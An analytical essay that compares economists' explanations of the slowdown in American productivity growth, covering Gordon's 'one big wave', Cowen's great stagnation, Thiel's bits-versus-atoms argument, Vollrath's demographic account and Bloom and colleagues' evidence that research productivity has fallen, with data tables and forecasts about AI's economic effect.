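Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that a few inventions mattered far more than all the others, whereas Huebner gave every event in his chronology the same weight. Gordon judges inventions by how they changed productivity and daily life once people adopted them. He thinks the United States had one great burst of growth and will not see another like it for at least a generation or two, but unlike Huebner, he doesn't think people are running out of things to invent.

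By the late 1990s, economists had spent 25 years trying to explain why productivity growth fell in the early 1970s. Gordon (1999), in *U.S. Economic Growth Since 1870*, suggested that they should instead explain the 60 years of fast growth between the First World War and the early 1970s. Productivity had also grown slowly in the late nineteenth century, so slow growth was perhaps normal. He called the rise and fall in growth "one big wave".

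### The shape of the wave

Gordon's figures cover American private business outside farming and housing. He measured growth between normal years to keep the Depression and the world wars from distorting the averages.

| Period | TFP growth, unadjusted (% a year) | TFP growth, adjusted (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1871–1891 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 1891–1913 | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| 1913–1928 | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| 1928–1950 | 1.90 | 1.01 |
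| 1950–1964 | 2.35 | 1.86 |
| 1964–1972 | 2.07 | 1.69 |
| 1972–1979 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| 1979–1988 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 1988–1996 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Output from the same labor and capital would double in 30 years at the unadjusted growth rate for 1950–64, compared with 124 years at the rate for 1871–91.

The unadjusted figures count an hour of a surgeon's work and an hour of a dishwasher's as equal. To adjust for the changing mix of workers, statisticians weight hours by what people of a given age, sex and education earn. If hours grow by 1% a year and better schooling makes the average hour worth 0.5% more each year, labor input grows by 1.5%. If labor's share of income is two-thirds, the adjustment lowers TFP growth by a third of a percentage point. Gordon had no suitable data from before 1913, so he assumed that labor quality improved by 0.5% a year. The very low adjusted figure for 1871–91 depends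 on that assumption.

Capital also needs an adjustment for its mix of equipment and buildings. A computer goes out of date in a few years, so it must earn back its price much faster than a building. A dollar of computers therefore counts for more capital input than a dollar of buildings. American firms moved steadily from buildings toward equipment after 1935, so their capital input grew faster than the unadjusted total of their capital.

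Gordon also corrected the quantity of capital. Standard estimates assume that businesses scrap trucks, tractors and buildings at a fixed age. But during the Depression and the Second World War, when private investment almost stopped, businesses kept old equipment running. Gordon added this equipment to the count, along with government-owned capital that private firms operated, such as the Ford plant at Willow Run that built B-24 bombers. These corrections raise the growth of capital by 1.23 percentage points a year from 1928 to 1950 and reduce it afterward. Because capital's share of income is about a third, they lower TFP growth in the earlier period by roughly 0.4 points a year.

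After all the adjustments, TFP growth was about 1% a year from 1891 to 1950, about 1.8% from 1950 to 1972, and close to zero after 1979. Better measurement of inputs explains little of the slowdown. Between 1913–72 and 1972–96, TFP growth fell by 1.02 percentage points without the adjustments and by 0.79 with them.

The date of the peak is much less certain. The 1999 paper places it in 1950–72. A year later, Gordon's *Interpreting the "One Big Wave" in U.S. Long-Term Productivity Growth* put the peak of the standard data in 1928–50. His *Revisiting U. S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century* (2010) made further corrections that generally lowered estimated growth in 1928–50 and raised it after 1950, but still found by far the fastest growth in 1928–50. Estimates for those years depend on how much equipment was in use and on prices between 1914 and 1947, which Gordon had called a "black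 hole" in the data.

When the economist William Nordhaus reviewed Gordon's 2016 book for The New York Review of Books, he built a second TFP series from other sources. In his series, TFP growth fell from 1.7% a year in 1890–1970 to 1.0% in 1970–2014, a slowdown about as large as the one in Gordon's series. But his series has no surge in the 1930s and 1940s, so Gordon's Depression-era peak may depend on the data he used.

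If growth peaked in the 1930s and 1940s, the Depression and the war may have caused part of it. Gordon thinks they did, according to Modica (2017), in *Productivity and progress*, a review by a Bureau of Labor Statistics economist. New Deal laws and wartime labor shortages raised wages, which gave firms a reason to find better ways of working, and the government paid for dams, bridges and war factories. In the 2000 paper, Gordon added that limits on immigration and imports had temporarily raised wages and, through them, productivity. Because none of these causes is an invention, the more they contributed to the wave, the less of it Gordon can credit to one-time inventions.

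### Inventions that could happen only once

Even so, Gordon's main explanation has always been the inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In 1999 he sorted them into four clusters: electricity; the internal combustion engine, with the cars, aircraft and suburbs that followed; chemistry, including plastics and drugs; and communications and entertainment, from the telephone to television. He mentioned a fifth, running water and sewers, which belongs on the list if welfare counts as well as productivity.

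His book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) describes at length how these inventions changed American life. In *The end of economic growth*, an edited extract, Gordon (2016) calls 1870–1970 the "special century" and argues that it was unrepeatable because so many of its achievements could happen only once.

Many of these changes went nearly as far as they could. No American household had electric wiring in 1880, but nearly every urban home did by 1940. The share of Americans living in towns and cities rose from 25% in 1870 to 74% in 1970, so it cannot triple again. Travel sped up from the pace of horses and sailing ships to that of the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, and passenger jets have not become faster since. Life expectancy at birth rose from 45 to 72, and much of that gain came from lower infant mortality, which cannot fall below zero.

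Gordon argues that since 1970 progress has been fast only in entertainment, communications and information technology. American businesses and households together spent about 7% of GDP on these in 2014. In other areas he finds modest improvements. The microwave oven is the only new kitchen appliance that made much difference, cars do the same job more safely and comfortably, and flying has become less pleasant.

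Simple arithmetic supports Gordon's case. If everything in that 7% became 10% cheaper to produce every year and nothing else improved, the whole economy would gain only about 0.7% a year. But the calculation leaves out any changes that computers make possible in other industries, which are the main reason economists expect so much from computers.

Gordon's categories are also a little unfair to recent inventions. He counts the telephone, radio and television among the great ones, so he can't dismiss the internet just because people use it to communicate and entertain themselves. His stronger point is that food, housing, transport, medicine and work all changed within the same few generations between 1870 and 1970. A revolution in one field has to be enormous to match that.

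### A special century with a slow first half

Measured productivity growth was unusually fast only in the second half of the special century. Output per hour grew by 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8% from 1920 to 1970, and 1.7% from 1970 to 2014. Growth was therefore only slightly faster in the decades when Americans got electric light, telephones and the Model T than in the decades after 1970.

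Part of Gordon's answer is that official figures miss much of what the great inventions did for people. He also borrows an argument from the economic historian Paul David, who found a gap of almost four decades between Thomas Edison's first power station in Manhattan, in 1882, and the jump in productivity growth in the early 1920s. Electricity was expensive at first, and manufacturers needed time to develop machinery that used it well. Cars also took time to spread, with the country going from 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 to 26.8 million three decades later.

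This well-documented delay makes slow growth hard to interpret. Weak productivity figures may mean that the latest inventions are minor, or that firms have not yet learned to use them. David made his argument about computers in 1990, and productivity growth revived from 1996 to 2004. Gordon takes the revival's brevity as a sign that the computer revolution was the lesser of the two.

Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, divides the slowdown since 1970 into two phases.

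| Annual growth (%) | 1920–1970 | 1970–2006 | 2006–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 3.71 | 3.17 | 1.35 |
| Hours worked | 0.89 | 1.42 | 0.38 |
| Output per hour | 2.82 | 1.75 | 0.97 |
| Output per person | 2.46 | 1.75 | 0.35 |

Productivity growth fell by about a percentage point after 1970, but total output held up because women were taking paid jobs and the baby boomers were starting work. After 2006, growth in both productivity and hours slowed. Slower growth in hours accounts for 1.04 points of the 1.82-point fall in output growth, or more than half of this second phase. The last row looks a little worse than the usual figures for GDP per head because, for recent decades, Gordon divides by the number of people aged 16 and over, which grew faster than the whole population.

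Productivity growth slowed even more in other rich countries. In Western Europe, growth in output per hour fell from 4.76% a year in 1950–70 to 0.55% in 2006–16. In Japan and the four "tiger" economies of East Asia (Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan), it fell from 6.71% to 1.45%. Gordon takes this as support for a common cause, that new inventions now do less for productivity. It does count against explanations that apply only to the United States. But these countries were also rebuilding after the war and adopting inventions that Americans already had, and that kind of growth slows as countries catch up.

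### Headwinds and forecasts

Gordon's pessimism in the 2016 book is only partly about innovation. He also expects four "headwinds" to hold back American incomes even if technology keeps improving at its recent pace: education, aging, inequality and government debt.

The headwind from education slows productivity growth itself. Americans averaged 7.6 years of schooling in 1915, 12.5 in 1980 and 14.0 in 2016, so average schooling grew 0.8% a year in the first period and 0.3% in the second. Once nearly everyone finishes high school, rising completion rates can no longer add to growth. Estimates that Gordon cites put education's contribution to growth at 0.41 percentage points a year in 1960–80 and 0.26 in 1980–2005, and a forecast for 2014–24 puts it at 0.10.

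Aging reduces the hours the average person works. The share of adults working or looking for work fell from 66.0% in 2007 to 62.8% in 2017, and by one estimate aging explains 2.5 of those 3.2 points.

In this accounting, inequality lowers what a typical person receives without lowering average income. After taxes and benefits, average income per adult grew by 1.30% a year between 1970 and 2014, but by only 0.97% for the bottom 90%. As for debt, Gordon expects budget pressures to limit benefits such as pensions. Neither headwind is evidence that technology has slowed, and government policy could change both.

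Gordon forecast that real disposable income for the median American would grow by 0.30% a year from 2015 to 2040. Modica puts Gordon's comparable figures at 2.25% for 1920–70 and 1.46% for 1970–2014. Over 25 years, income would rise by 8% at 0.30% a year and by 74% at 2.25%. Nordhaus reports a forecast of 0.7% a year for average income, which is higher mainly because it leaves out the effect of rising inequality.

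Gordon bases the forecast on labor productivity growth since 1970 but excludes the revival decade. Excluding it lowers average growth by about a quarter of a percentage point. The growth rates in his 2018 paper give an average increase in output per hour of 1.6% a year between 1970 and 2016 with that decade included and 1.3% without it. By leaving it out, Gordon assumes that nothing like the computer revival will happen again by 2040, which his critics dispute.

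Gordon's earlier forecasts were not always too gloomy, though. His 2010 paper predicted that output per hour in the whole economy would grow by 1.7% a year from 2007 to 2027, but over the decade to 2016 it grew by only 0.97% a year.

### Does a unique past imply a slow future?

Like every invention, electrification could transform the United States only once. The same was true of the railroad and the telegraph, yet the special century came after both. Gordon's argument therefore also depends on the claim that nothing in the next few decades will change as much of life as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.

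His argument from natural limits supports this claim where improvement has an endpoint. A house, for example, can't get better than comfortably warm all year. Medicine, by contrast, still has plenty of room to improve, though researchers may or may not find much better treatments. Gordon writes that medical progress has slowed since 1970 and that radiation and chemotherapy, both discovered before then, are still standard treatments for cancer.

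The historical record supports Gordon's argument less than it might seem to. Gordon stresses that growth is irregular, with virtually none before 1770, slow growth until 1870 and then a rapid century. Anyone who had extended the trend in 1770 or 1870 would have missed the faster growth that followed. Slow growth since 1970 is a sensible starting point for a forecast of the next ten years, but we can't tell from a single period of rapid growth whether such periods recur.

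In 2018 Gordon also considered four technologies that might raise productivity over the next 25 years (3-D printing, driverless vehicles, robots and AI) and expected all of them to have gradual effects. 3-D printing suits small batches better than mass production. He cited a 2015 contest in which robots had to climb steps, turn a valve and use a power drill. The winner took 45 minutes to do what a person could do in five or ten.

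This is good evidence about robots in 2015, but a poor basis for predicting what they will do in 2040. In 1900, Americans had only a few thousand cars, and they were unreliable. Gordon's book describes how much cars improved and spread over the next 30 years. He knows well how long great inventions take to mature, yet he judges the new ones largely by what they can do early in their development.

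Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and Gordon's colleague at Northwestern, argued that better science could change life in the foreseeable future as much as technology had in the century and a half since the Civil War. Gordon replied by taking the foreseeable future to be 50 years and calculating the growth this would require. Output per hour has grown by about 2% a year since 1865, which makes it about 19 times as high after 150 years. To rise as much in 50 years, it would have to grow by 6% a year, far faster than the United States has ever managed for long.

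The calculation is correct, but Gordon chose the 50-year period himself. Over a century, 3% a year would be enough. Mokyr was also talking about how much life would change. Gordon measured that change by productivity, although he insists elsewhere that productivity figures missed many of the greatest gains of the special century. His reply works better against the narrower idea that a burst of invention will soon produce very fast measured growth.

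Gordon also denies Mokyr's charge that he thinks everything important already exists. He accepts that inventors are busy, and points out that the number of US patents granted rose by 28% between 2006 and 2016, while productivity growth was very weak. In his view new ideas have become harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues report, and many of them will do little for productivity. Solar panels, for example, reduce the labor needed to generate electricity, but people still have to distribute it and repair the lines.

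Nordhaus accepts that growth has slowed but doubts that there is a single cause. He calls it "a decline from one thousand cuts", including higher energy prices, more regulation, the shift from manufacturing to services and the shortage of fundamental inventions. If he is right, the end of the great inventions explains only part of the slowdown, and some of the rest may be reversible. He also calls the long-run forecasts "highly speculative". Weak investment is another possible cause. Net investment fell from 3.45% of the business capital stock in 1950–86 to 1.50% in 2010–15. Gordon replies that causation runs both ways, since firms have less reason to invest when the economy grows slowly.

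Gordon's account is compatible with a few years of fast productivity growth, because it already allows for one revival that lasted about a decade. It would be hard to reconcile with 20 years of growth near the 1920–70 rate.

### Gordon on AI

AI is the obvious candidate for a new great invention. In 2018 Gordon described it as having steadily replaced jobs for at least two decades, through voice recognition on customer service lines, online booking and Amazon's book recommendations. He expected the change to stay gradual. Jobs for young lawyers had become scarcer as computers got good at searching for legal precedents, while in radiology computers still mainly assisted doctors. These examples predate modern language models, which do a much wider range of work.

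Gordon had not changed his mind by March 2025. "It's not going to be a revolution," he told Marketplace in *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). He expects AI to raise productivity less than electricity or computers did, because he doubts that it can automate a large enough share of work tasks to matter much to the economy. He has a $400 bet on this decade's productivity growth with the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and said he would be happy for the economy if AI surprised him. In November 2026, Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* described Mokyr as less worried about AI than about the social and political institutions around it.

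The evidence so far fits Gordon's view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth still appeared small, and that most firms were using it lightly or not at all. But a great invention can also have small effects at this stage. Electricity had not raised productivity growth by 1890, eight years after Edison opened his power station.

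## The great stagnation thesis

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, agrees with Gordon that the great inventions of the past have delivered most of their benefits, but he has always expected growth to recover. He made the argument in a short book, *The Great Stagnation* (2011), his name for the slow growth of rich countries since about 1973. According to a review by the economist David Henderson for the Cato Institute, Cowen believed that Americans had prospered from three kinds of "low-hanging fruit": cheap land, technological breakthroughs, and bright children who had little schooling.

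Schooling fits this pattern best. In 1900, only 6.4% of young Americans finished high school. The share peaked at 80% in the late 1960s and had slipped to about 74% by the time Cowen wrote. By then, 40% of Americans aged 18 to 24 attended college, which had been rare in 1900. As Gordon also argues, a country can make the shift to mass education only once. Cowen thought that the weakest students entering college could not write a clear sentence, so enrolling more of them would bring smaller gains.

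Land is a much weaker explanation. Cheap land had run out by about 1900, long before the fast growth of the 1950s and 1960s. Henderson also points out that rent fell from 6–8% of national income in the 1900s to 2.2% in 2009, which suggests that land has become less important to the economy.

Cowen based his argument about technology partly on Huebner's count of innovations per person. Henderson objected that everyone can use the same innovation, so a larger population doesn't reduce its benefit to each person. That is a good reason to prefer innovations per year when explaining living standards, and that number kept rising until about 1980 on Huebner's own curve.

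### What median income shows

Cowen's main evidence is median income, the income of the family in the middle. In the newspaper column *Innovation Is Doing Little for Incomes*, Cowen (2011) reported that inflation-adjusted American median income more than doubled between 1947 and 1973 but rose by only 22% between 1973 and 2004. Those figures imply growth of at least 2.7% a year in the first period and about 0.6% in the second. Most other rich countries also slowed after the early 1970s, so Cowen looked for a common cause and proposed that technology had reached a plateau.

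Several critics replied that Tyler Cowen had found a change in how income is distributed. The social scientist Lane Kenworthy compared median income with GDP per family, in figures that appear in Asymptosis' *It’s Not the Innovation, It’s the Distribution. Lane Kenworthy on Tyler Cowen*.

| Annual growth (%) | 1947–1973 | 1973–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per family | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Median family income | 2.7 | 0.7 |

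Growth in median income fell by 2 percentage points, but growth in GDP per family fell by only 0.9. A general slowdown therefore accounts for a little less than half of the decline in the typical family's income growth.

The same point holds in dollars. Median family income was $64,000 in 2007. If it had kept pace with GDP per family since the mid-1970s, it would have been about $90,000. If it had kept growing at its own earlier rate, it would have been about $125,000. (Cowen put the typical income in 2011 at around $50,000 and what it could have been at more than $90,000.)

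Kling wrote in a 2011 post for the economics website Econlib that, on these numbers, the Great Stagnation becomes the "Great Redistribution". He thought immigration and changes in marriage and family structure were more likely causes than a shortage of inventions.

Cowen had already answered part of this on his blog Marginal Revolution, in *Median-itis and The Great Stagnation* (2011). He wrote that his thesis was about the living standards of the average household and "not the total amount of innovation, which remains quite high". He thought recent innovations benefited fewer people, and gave the example of the Kindle, which frequent travelers loved but the median American didn't own.

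This position is coherent, but it makes median income a poor test of whether technology has slowed. Henderson adds that Cowen gave examples of inventions that mostly help the well-off, but no data showing that such inventions had become more typical. The fall in the growth of GDP per family is better evidence of a technological slowdown, and it is less than half as large as the fall in the growth of median income.

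### Thiel on computers and everything else

Cowen dedicated the book to Peter Thiel, as he mentioned in a comment on Econlib (2011). Thiel cofounded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook. His best-known line on the subject is "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters," which refers to the maximum length of a Twitter post at the time. Wang's *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?* traces the line to the manifesto of Thiel's venture fund.

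Thiel thinks that since about 1970 progress has been fast in "the world of bits" and slow in "the world of atoms", according to quotations that Ngo and Nixon compiled from his essays and interviews. He gives evidence from several fields:

- **Transport.** Travel got faster for centuries, until airlines retired the supersonic Concorde in 2003.
- **Energy.** A barrel of oil cost $2 in 1973 and more than $100 in 2012, before adjusting for inflation. Nuclear power never became as cheap as its promoters had promised in 1954.
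- **Medicine.** President Nixon's war on cancer was supposed to succeed by 1976. American men's life expectancy rose by 4.7 years between 1970 and 1990 and by 3.8 years between 1990 and 2010.
- **Farming.** Grain yields rose by 126% from 1950 to 1980, but by only 47% over the next three decades.

Thiel concluded in a 2011 essay for *National Review* that progress in computers and failure in energy had "roughly canceled each other out", citing weak wage growth since 1973 as evidence. Pollack (2011) quotes the essay at length in *Whither Hence?*.

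The evidence is uneven. Life expectancy kept rising in the second period, though about a fifth more slowly. The slowdown in farm yields looks smaller in absolute amounts than in percentages. If yields were 100 in 1950, they were 226 in 1980 and about 332 three decades later, a gain of 126 units followed by one of about 106. The price of oil reflects politics and demand as well as technology. Thiel thought that, without dramatic breakthroughs, the alternative to expensive oil might be dirty coal rather than wind or solar, but by 2020 Cowen listed affordable solar power among the signs of recovery.

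Thiel's income comparison exaggerates the slowdown after 1972. He says that average American incomes rose by 350% between 1932 and 1972 and by 22% between 1972 and 2012. But 1932 was near the bottom of the Depression, so much of the first gain was recovery. The 22% figure looks like a median, not an average, since the growth rate in Kenworthy's table implies that GDP per family rose by about 77% between 1973 and 2007.

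Even so, few people would dispute his basic contrast between computers and airplanes. Explaining why they diverged is harder. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, Thiel called the slowdown "overdetermined", meaning that it has more causes than would be needed to produce it. He mentioned overregulation, bad educational institutions and the possibility that discoveries have become harder in some fields, such as particle physics. But he stressed fear most. Nuclear weapons showed that science could destroy the world, and he thinks that by around 1970 this had made people less willing to pursue progress. He still favors deregulation and calls the slowdown a catastrophe, though he admits that some of the dangers were real.

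Thiel's explanation fits nuclear power well, because protest and safety rules held it back. The explanation is harder to test across the whole economy. Software faced few rules and advanced quickly, but it is also cheap to write, test and copy, so it might have advanced faster than aviation whatever the rules.

### Vollrath's slowdown from success

Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, thinks that most of the recent slowdown in growth did not result from anyone's failure. In his book *Fully Grown* (2020), he asks why American GDP per person grew by 2.25% a year from 1950 to 2000 but only 1.00% a year from 2000 to 2016. In his slides for a talk on the book, also titled *Fully Grown* (2021), he breaks down the difference as follows.

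| Cause | Effect on annual growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Smaller families and aging | −0.80 |
| Shift from goods to services | −0.20 |
| Less movement of workers and business between firms | −0.15 |
| Fewer people moving to another area | −0.10 |
| Taxes, regulation, trade and inequality | 0 |
| Total | −1.25 |

The baby boomers raised the number of workers per person when they started work and are now lowering it as they retire. They had small families, so fewer young workers are replacing them. Vollrath (2020), in *Slow economic growth is a sign of success*, counts this as good news because women could go to college, enter professions and use reliable contraception, and many chose to marry later and have fewer children. The shift to services also followed from success, because factories made goods so cheaply that people had money left for health care, education and travel. Productivity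 grows more slowly in services, so average growth fell.

Vollrath bases this breakdown on growth accounting like Solow's. Between the two periods, the contribution of human capital (the amount and skill of the work done per person) fell by 1.11 points. Productivity's contribution fell by only 0.25, from 1.51 to 1.26, and physical capital's rose by 0.10. The 0.80 points in the table match the change in workers per person alone. Slower growth in schooling subtracted another 0.39 points, which supports what Cowen and Gordon say about education. The two sets of figures don't fit together exactly, since services, reallocation and mobility add up to 0.45 points, more than the fall in productivity growth. By either set of figures, slower technological progress could explain little more than a third of the slowdown.

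But Vollrath and Cowen are explaining different slowdowns. Clancy notes in *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown* that Vollrath's book is about the years since 2000, not the slowdown that began around 1970. More than half of Vollrath's benchmark period, 1950 to 2000, falls within Cowen's stagnation.

The economist Edward Glaeser reports in the Manhattan Institute's *‘Fully Grown’ Review* that the employed share of the population rose from 39% to 49% between 1970 and 2000, which by itself added about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth in output per person. Output per worker grew by 1.38% a year in that period and by 1.29% a year from 2000 to 2019. So, as in Gordon's figures, the rush of women and baby boomers into work made up for slow growth in output per worker. When the rush ended, growth in output per person fell. Demography explains the timing of that later fall very well, but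 it does not explain the drop in productivity growth in the 1970s.

International figures also support Vollrath's emphasis on demography. *The Wealth of Working Nations* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, 2023) found that Japan's GDP per working-age adult grew by 31.9% between 1998 and 2019, slightly more than the 29.5% in the United States. Japan's GDP per person grew slowly mainly because so many Japanese had retired.

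Aging may also reduce productivity. In *The Effect of Population Aging on Economic Growth*, Maestas, Mullen and Powell compared American states that aged at different speeds because of their existing age structures. They estimate that aging cut growth in GDP per person by 0.3 percentage points a year between 1980 and 2010, and that two-thirds of this came from slower growth in labor productivity. If they are right, aging caused part of what looks like a technological slowdown in the statistics.

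Vollrath's claim that regulation had no effect is more open to dispute. He reports that, across states and industries, more regulation was associated with slightly faster growth, if anything, which counts against the idea that rules slow everything down. But a comparison of existing industries leaves out industries that rules prevented from starting, and growing industries may attract more rules. Glaeser thinks land-use limits hold back construction and the way Medicaid pays for care gives providers little reason to cut costs. He suspects overregulation also explains why Americans start fewer businesses and move less often.

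These last two changes could also have harmless causes. Clancy's *The slowdown we wanted* cites research suggesting that slower population growth reduces the number of new firms, and that people move less because they have become attached to where they live. The share of Los Angeles's American-born residents who were born in California rose from 20% in 1960 to 71% in 2010. If both explanations are right, voluntary choices about family, work and home account for as much as 1.05 of the 1.25 points, before counting the shift to services.

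### Why the cause matters

If the easiest inventions are gone, any law of progress is doubtful. As with the complexity brake, harder problems could slow progress more than better tools speed it up, and percentage growth could keep falling however well governments managed the economy.

Thiel's diagnosis is more compatible with Kurzweil's theory of accelerating returns. If rules and fear hold back nuclear power or new drugs, the feedback from one technology to the next still exists, and a country could unblock it by changing its laws or attitudes. *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, classes Thiel's account as a social theory because it attributes stagnation to avoidable choices.

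A fall in the number of workers per person, on the other hand, is weak evidence about technology, because a country with many pensioners can have the same machines and medicines as one with few. Vollrath expects the demographic drag to last several more decades but recommends immigration to offset it, according to strategy+business' *The upside of slow growth*. His account still does not support Kurzweil. Accelerating returns would require productivity growth to rise, and it stayed close to steady, slipping from 1.51% to 1.26%.

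Population and ideas are also linked over the long run. At a panel covered in Reason's *Is the Great Stagnation Over?* (2021), Vollrath observed that more people generally produce more ideas, so a shrinking population might slow innovation.

### Cowen's later forecasts

In January 2011 Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that "our current technological plateau won't last forever". He expected it to end within about twenty years, though not in the next few. He argued that the next big thing, the internet, was already here, but that institutions still treated it as an add-on and had not reorganized around it.

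By late 2020, Tyler Cowen thought the stagnation might be nearing its end. After the first successful mRNA vaccines, the language model GPT-3 and new SpaceX launches, he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Is the Great Stagnation over?* (2020) that his 2011 forecast was "no longer looking so absurd". A month later, in Marginal Revolution's *What might an end to the Great Stagnation consist of?* (2020), he said the stagnation was "almost certainly" over in the biomedical sciences, but less obviously elsewhere. He suggested that TFP growth might reach 5% or more in 2021, its highest level ever, and stay very high for a few years. He warned that this would not be proof of a lasting recovery, and that official figures might attribute much of the vaccine-driven rebound to extra inputs.

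American TFP grew quickly in 2021, though by less than 5%, and fell the next year, so the second part of the forecast was clearly wrong, at least for the United States. At the 2021 panel, Cowen had been more careful about what the figures would show. He said a malaria vaccine could save huge numbers of lives in poor countries without raising American GDP, and the damage that clean energy prevents would not appear in the statistics. When asked why the stagnation might still be going on ten years later, he joked that people would have slunk back into their sloth.

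Tyler Cowen does not expect AI to cause explosive growth, a view he defended in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In January 2026 he forecast that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual American GDP growth and considered a full point possible, according to the interview summary in TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026). His main reason was that government, nonprofits, higher education and much of health care make up about half of the economy and change very slowly. If AI did nothing for that half, the other half would have to grow a full point faster each year to match his forecast.

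In another interview, Sana Labs' *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen called this part of the economy "awfully sluggish" and said that startups might need a generation to displace the incumbents. He thought the revolution in coding had already arrived, but wasn't sure how much everything else would benefit from better software. He cited as a precedent the years 1995 to 1998, when information technology and better inventory management raised productivity growth by about half a point.

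That is a single precedent from a narrower technology, so his forecast is better read as an informed guess than an estimate. The forecast also departs from his 2011 explanation, which was that rich countries were short of inventions that could transform ordinary life. He now sees a powerful invention and expects institutions to be slow to use it, which is closer to Thiel's complaint. An extra half point of annual growth would still matter, because it would cut the doubling time of an economy growing by 2% a year from 35 years to 28.

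## The evidence that research has become less productive

Gordon and Cowen infer from slow growth that important inventions have become scarcer. But growth can also slow because a country does less research. Bloom and his coauthors checked for this by measuring research effort as well as results. In nearly every case they examined, effort had risen enormously while results stayed flat or fell slightly.

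### Dividing growth by effort

In many economic models, a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a fixed percentage rate forever. Research productivity in these models is constant, so a government that permanently funds more researchers gets permanently faster growth. Bloom and colleagues tested the assumption of constant productivity by measuring research productivity over time.

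In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb define an idea as something that raises productivity, chip density or crop yields by a given percentage. They concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" converts research spending into a number of effective researchers by dividing it by the average income of men with a bachelor's degree. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million in a year when such a man earns $50,000, and later spends $20 million when he earns $100,000. Both budgets pay for 200 effective researchers. Without this adjustment, rising wages alone would make research look less productive. The method also partly accounts for differences in talent. If laboratories expand by hiring less able people at lower pay, their spending rises by less than their headcount, and so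 does the measured number of effective researchers.

### Computer chips

Moore's law is the clearest case because the rate of growth it describes hardly changed. That rate is 41% a year, or about 35% with continuous compounding, which Bloom's team uses to calculate growth rates.

Chip density was growing at about 35% a year in both 1971 and 2014, but research effort was 18 times greater in 2014. Research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by research effort, therefore fell by a factor of 18 in 43 years. It declined by about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every 10 years.

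The entire fall in research productivity comes from rising research effort, because the team assumed that chip density grew at a constant rate. If Moore's law slowed during those years, productivity fell even further. If productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, 18 times as many researchers would have produced 18 times the growth rate, and chip density would have been doubling about every six weeks by 2014.

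The effort figure covers 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment worldwide. Companies like IBM and Samsung also do research unrelated to chips, so the team used their patents to estimate how much of their spending to count. Depending on the method, the estimated increase ranges from 8 to 26 times. Counting Intel alone gives an increase of 347 times, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company.

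### Crops and medicine

For crops, the team compared the growth of American yields per acre with public and private research spending. They smoothed the yields to remove the effects of weather. The narrow measure of research covers breeding and genetic modification, and the broad one adds crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides. These are the changes between 1969 and 2009, from the 2017 working paper that preceded the published article:

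| Crop | Rise in effort, narrow | Fall in research productivity, narrow | Rise in effort, broad | Fall in research productivity, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23.0 times | 52.2 times | 5.3 times | 12.0 times |
| Soybeans | 23.4 times | 18.7 times | 7.3 times | 5.8 times |
| Cotton | 10.6 times | 3.8 times | 1.7 times | rose |
| Wheat | 6.1 times | 11.7 times | 2.0 times | 3.8 times |

Research productivity fell in seven of the eight comparisons, but the size of the fall depends heavily on what counts as research. For cotton, research productivity rose by 1.3% a year when crop protection is counted.

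In medicine, the team counted new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Approvals showed little trend between 1970 and 2015, while drug companies' research effort rose ninefold. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but it then partly recovered, leaving an overall fall by a factor of 5 by 2014. Because a count gives minor and major drugs equal weight, the team also estimated the years of life saved as fewer people died of cancer and heart disease.

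Research spending on each disease was hard to get, so "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" instead counted either all scientific publications about the disease or only those reporting clinical trials. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year by 2006. For breast cancer, the figure fell from around 16 years to less than one.

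The cancer data are weaker evidence than the chip data, because scientists may publish more papers without doing more research, and research can take many years to save lives. Measured by all cancer publications instead of trials alone, research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2 between 1975 and 2006. In both cancer series, productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so research in a field can get easier for a while before it gets harder.

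### Firms and the whole economy

Chips, crops and medicine may not be typical, so Bloom's team also looked at American companies listed on the stock market. They compared each company's research spending with its growth in sales, stock market value, employment and sales per worker. Among 469 companies with data for three decades, research effort rose by a factor of 3.8, while research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell by a factor of 9.2. Research productivity rose at only about 12% of these companies.

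A company's sales depend on many things besides its ideas, and successful companies tend to grow more slowly as they mature. The team's main sample also leaves out any decade in which a company's sales shrank. When the team relaxed that rule, research productivity still fell by a factor of 6 to 8.

For the American economy as a whole, the team compared TFP growth in each decade with research effort. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, effort rose by a factor of 23, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth fell by a factor of about 1.8. Multiplying the two factors gives a 41-fold fall in research productivity, a little over 5% a year, or a halving about every 13 years.

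At that rate, the United States would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Effort doubled only about every 16 years, which fits the decline in TFP growth. The implications for long-run growth depend on how long research effort can keep rising.

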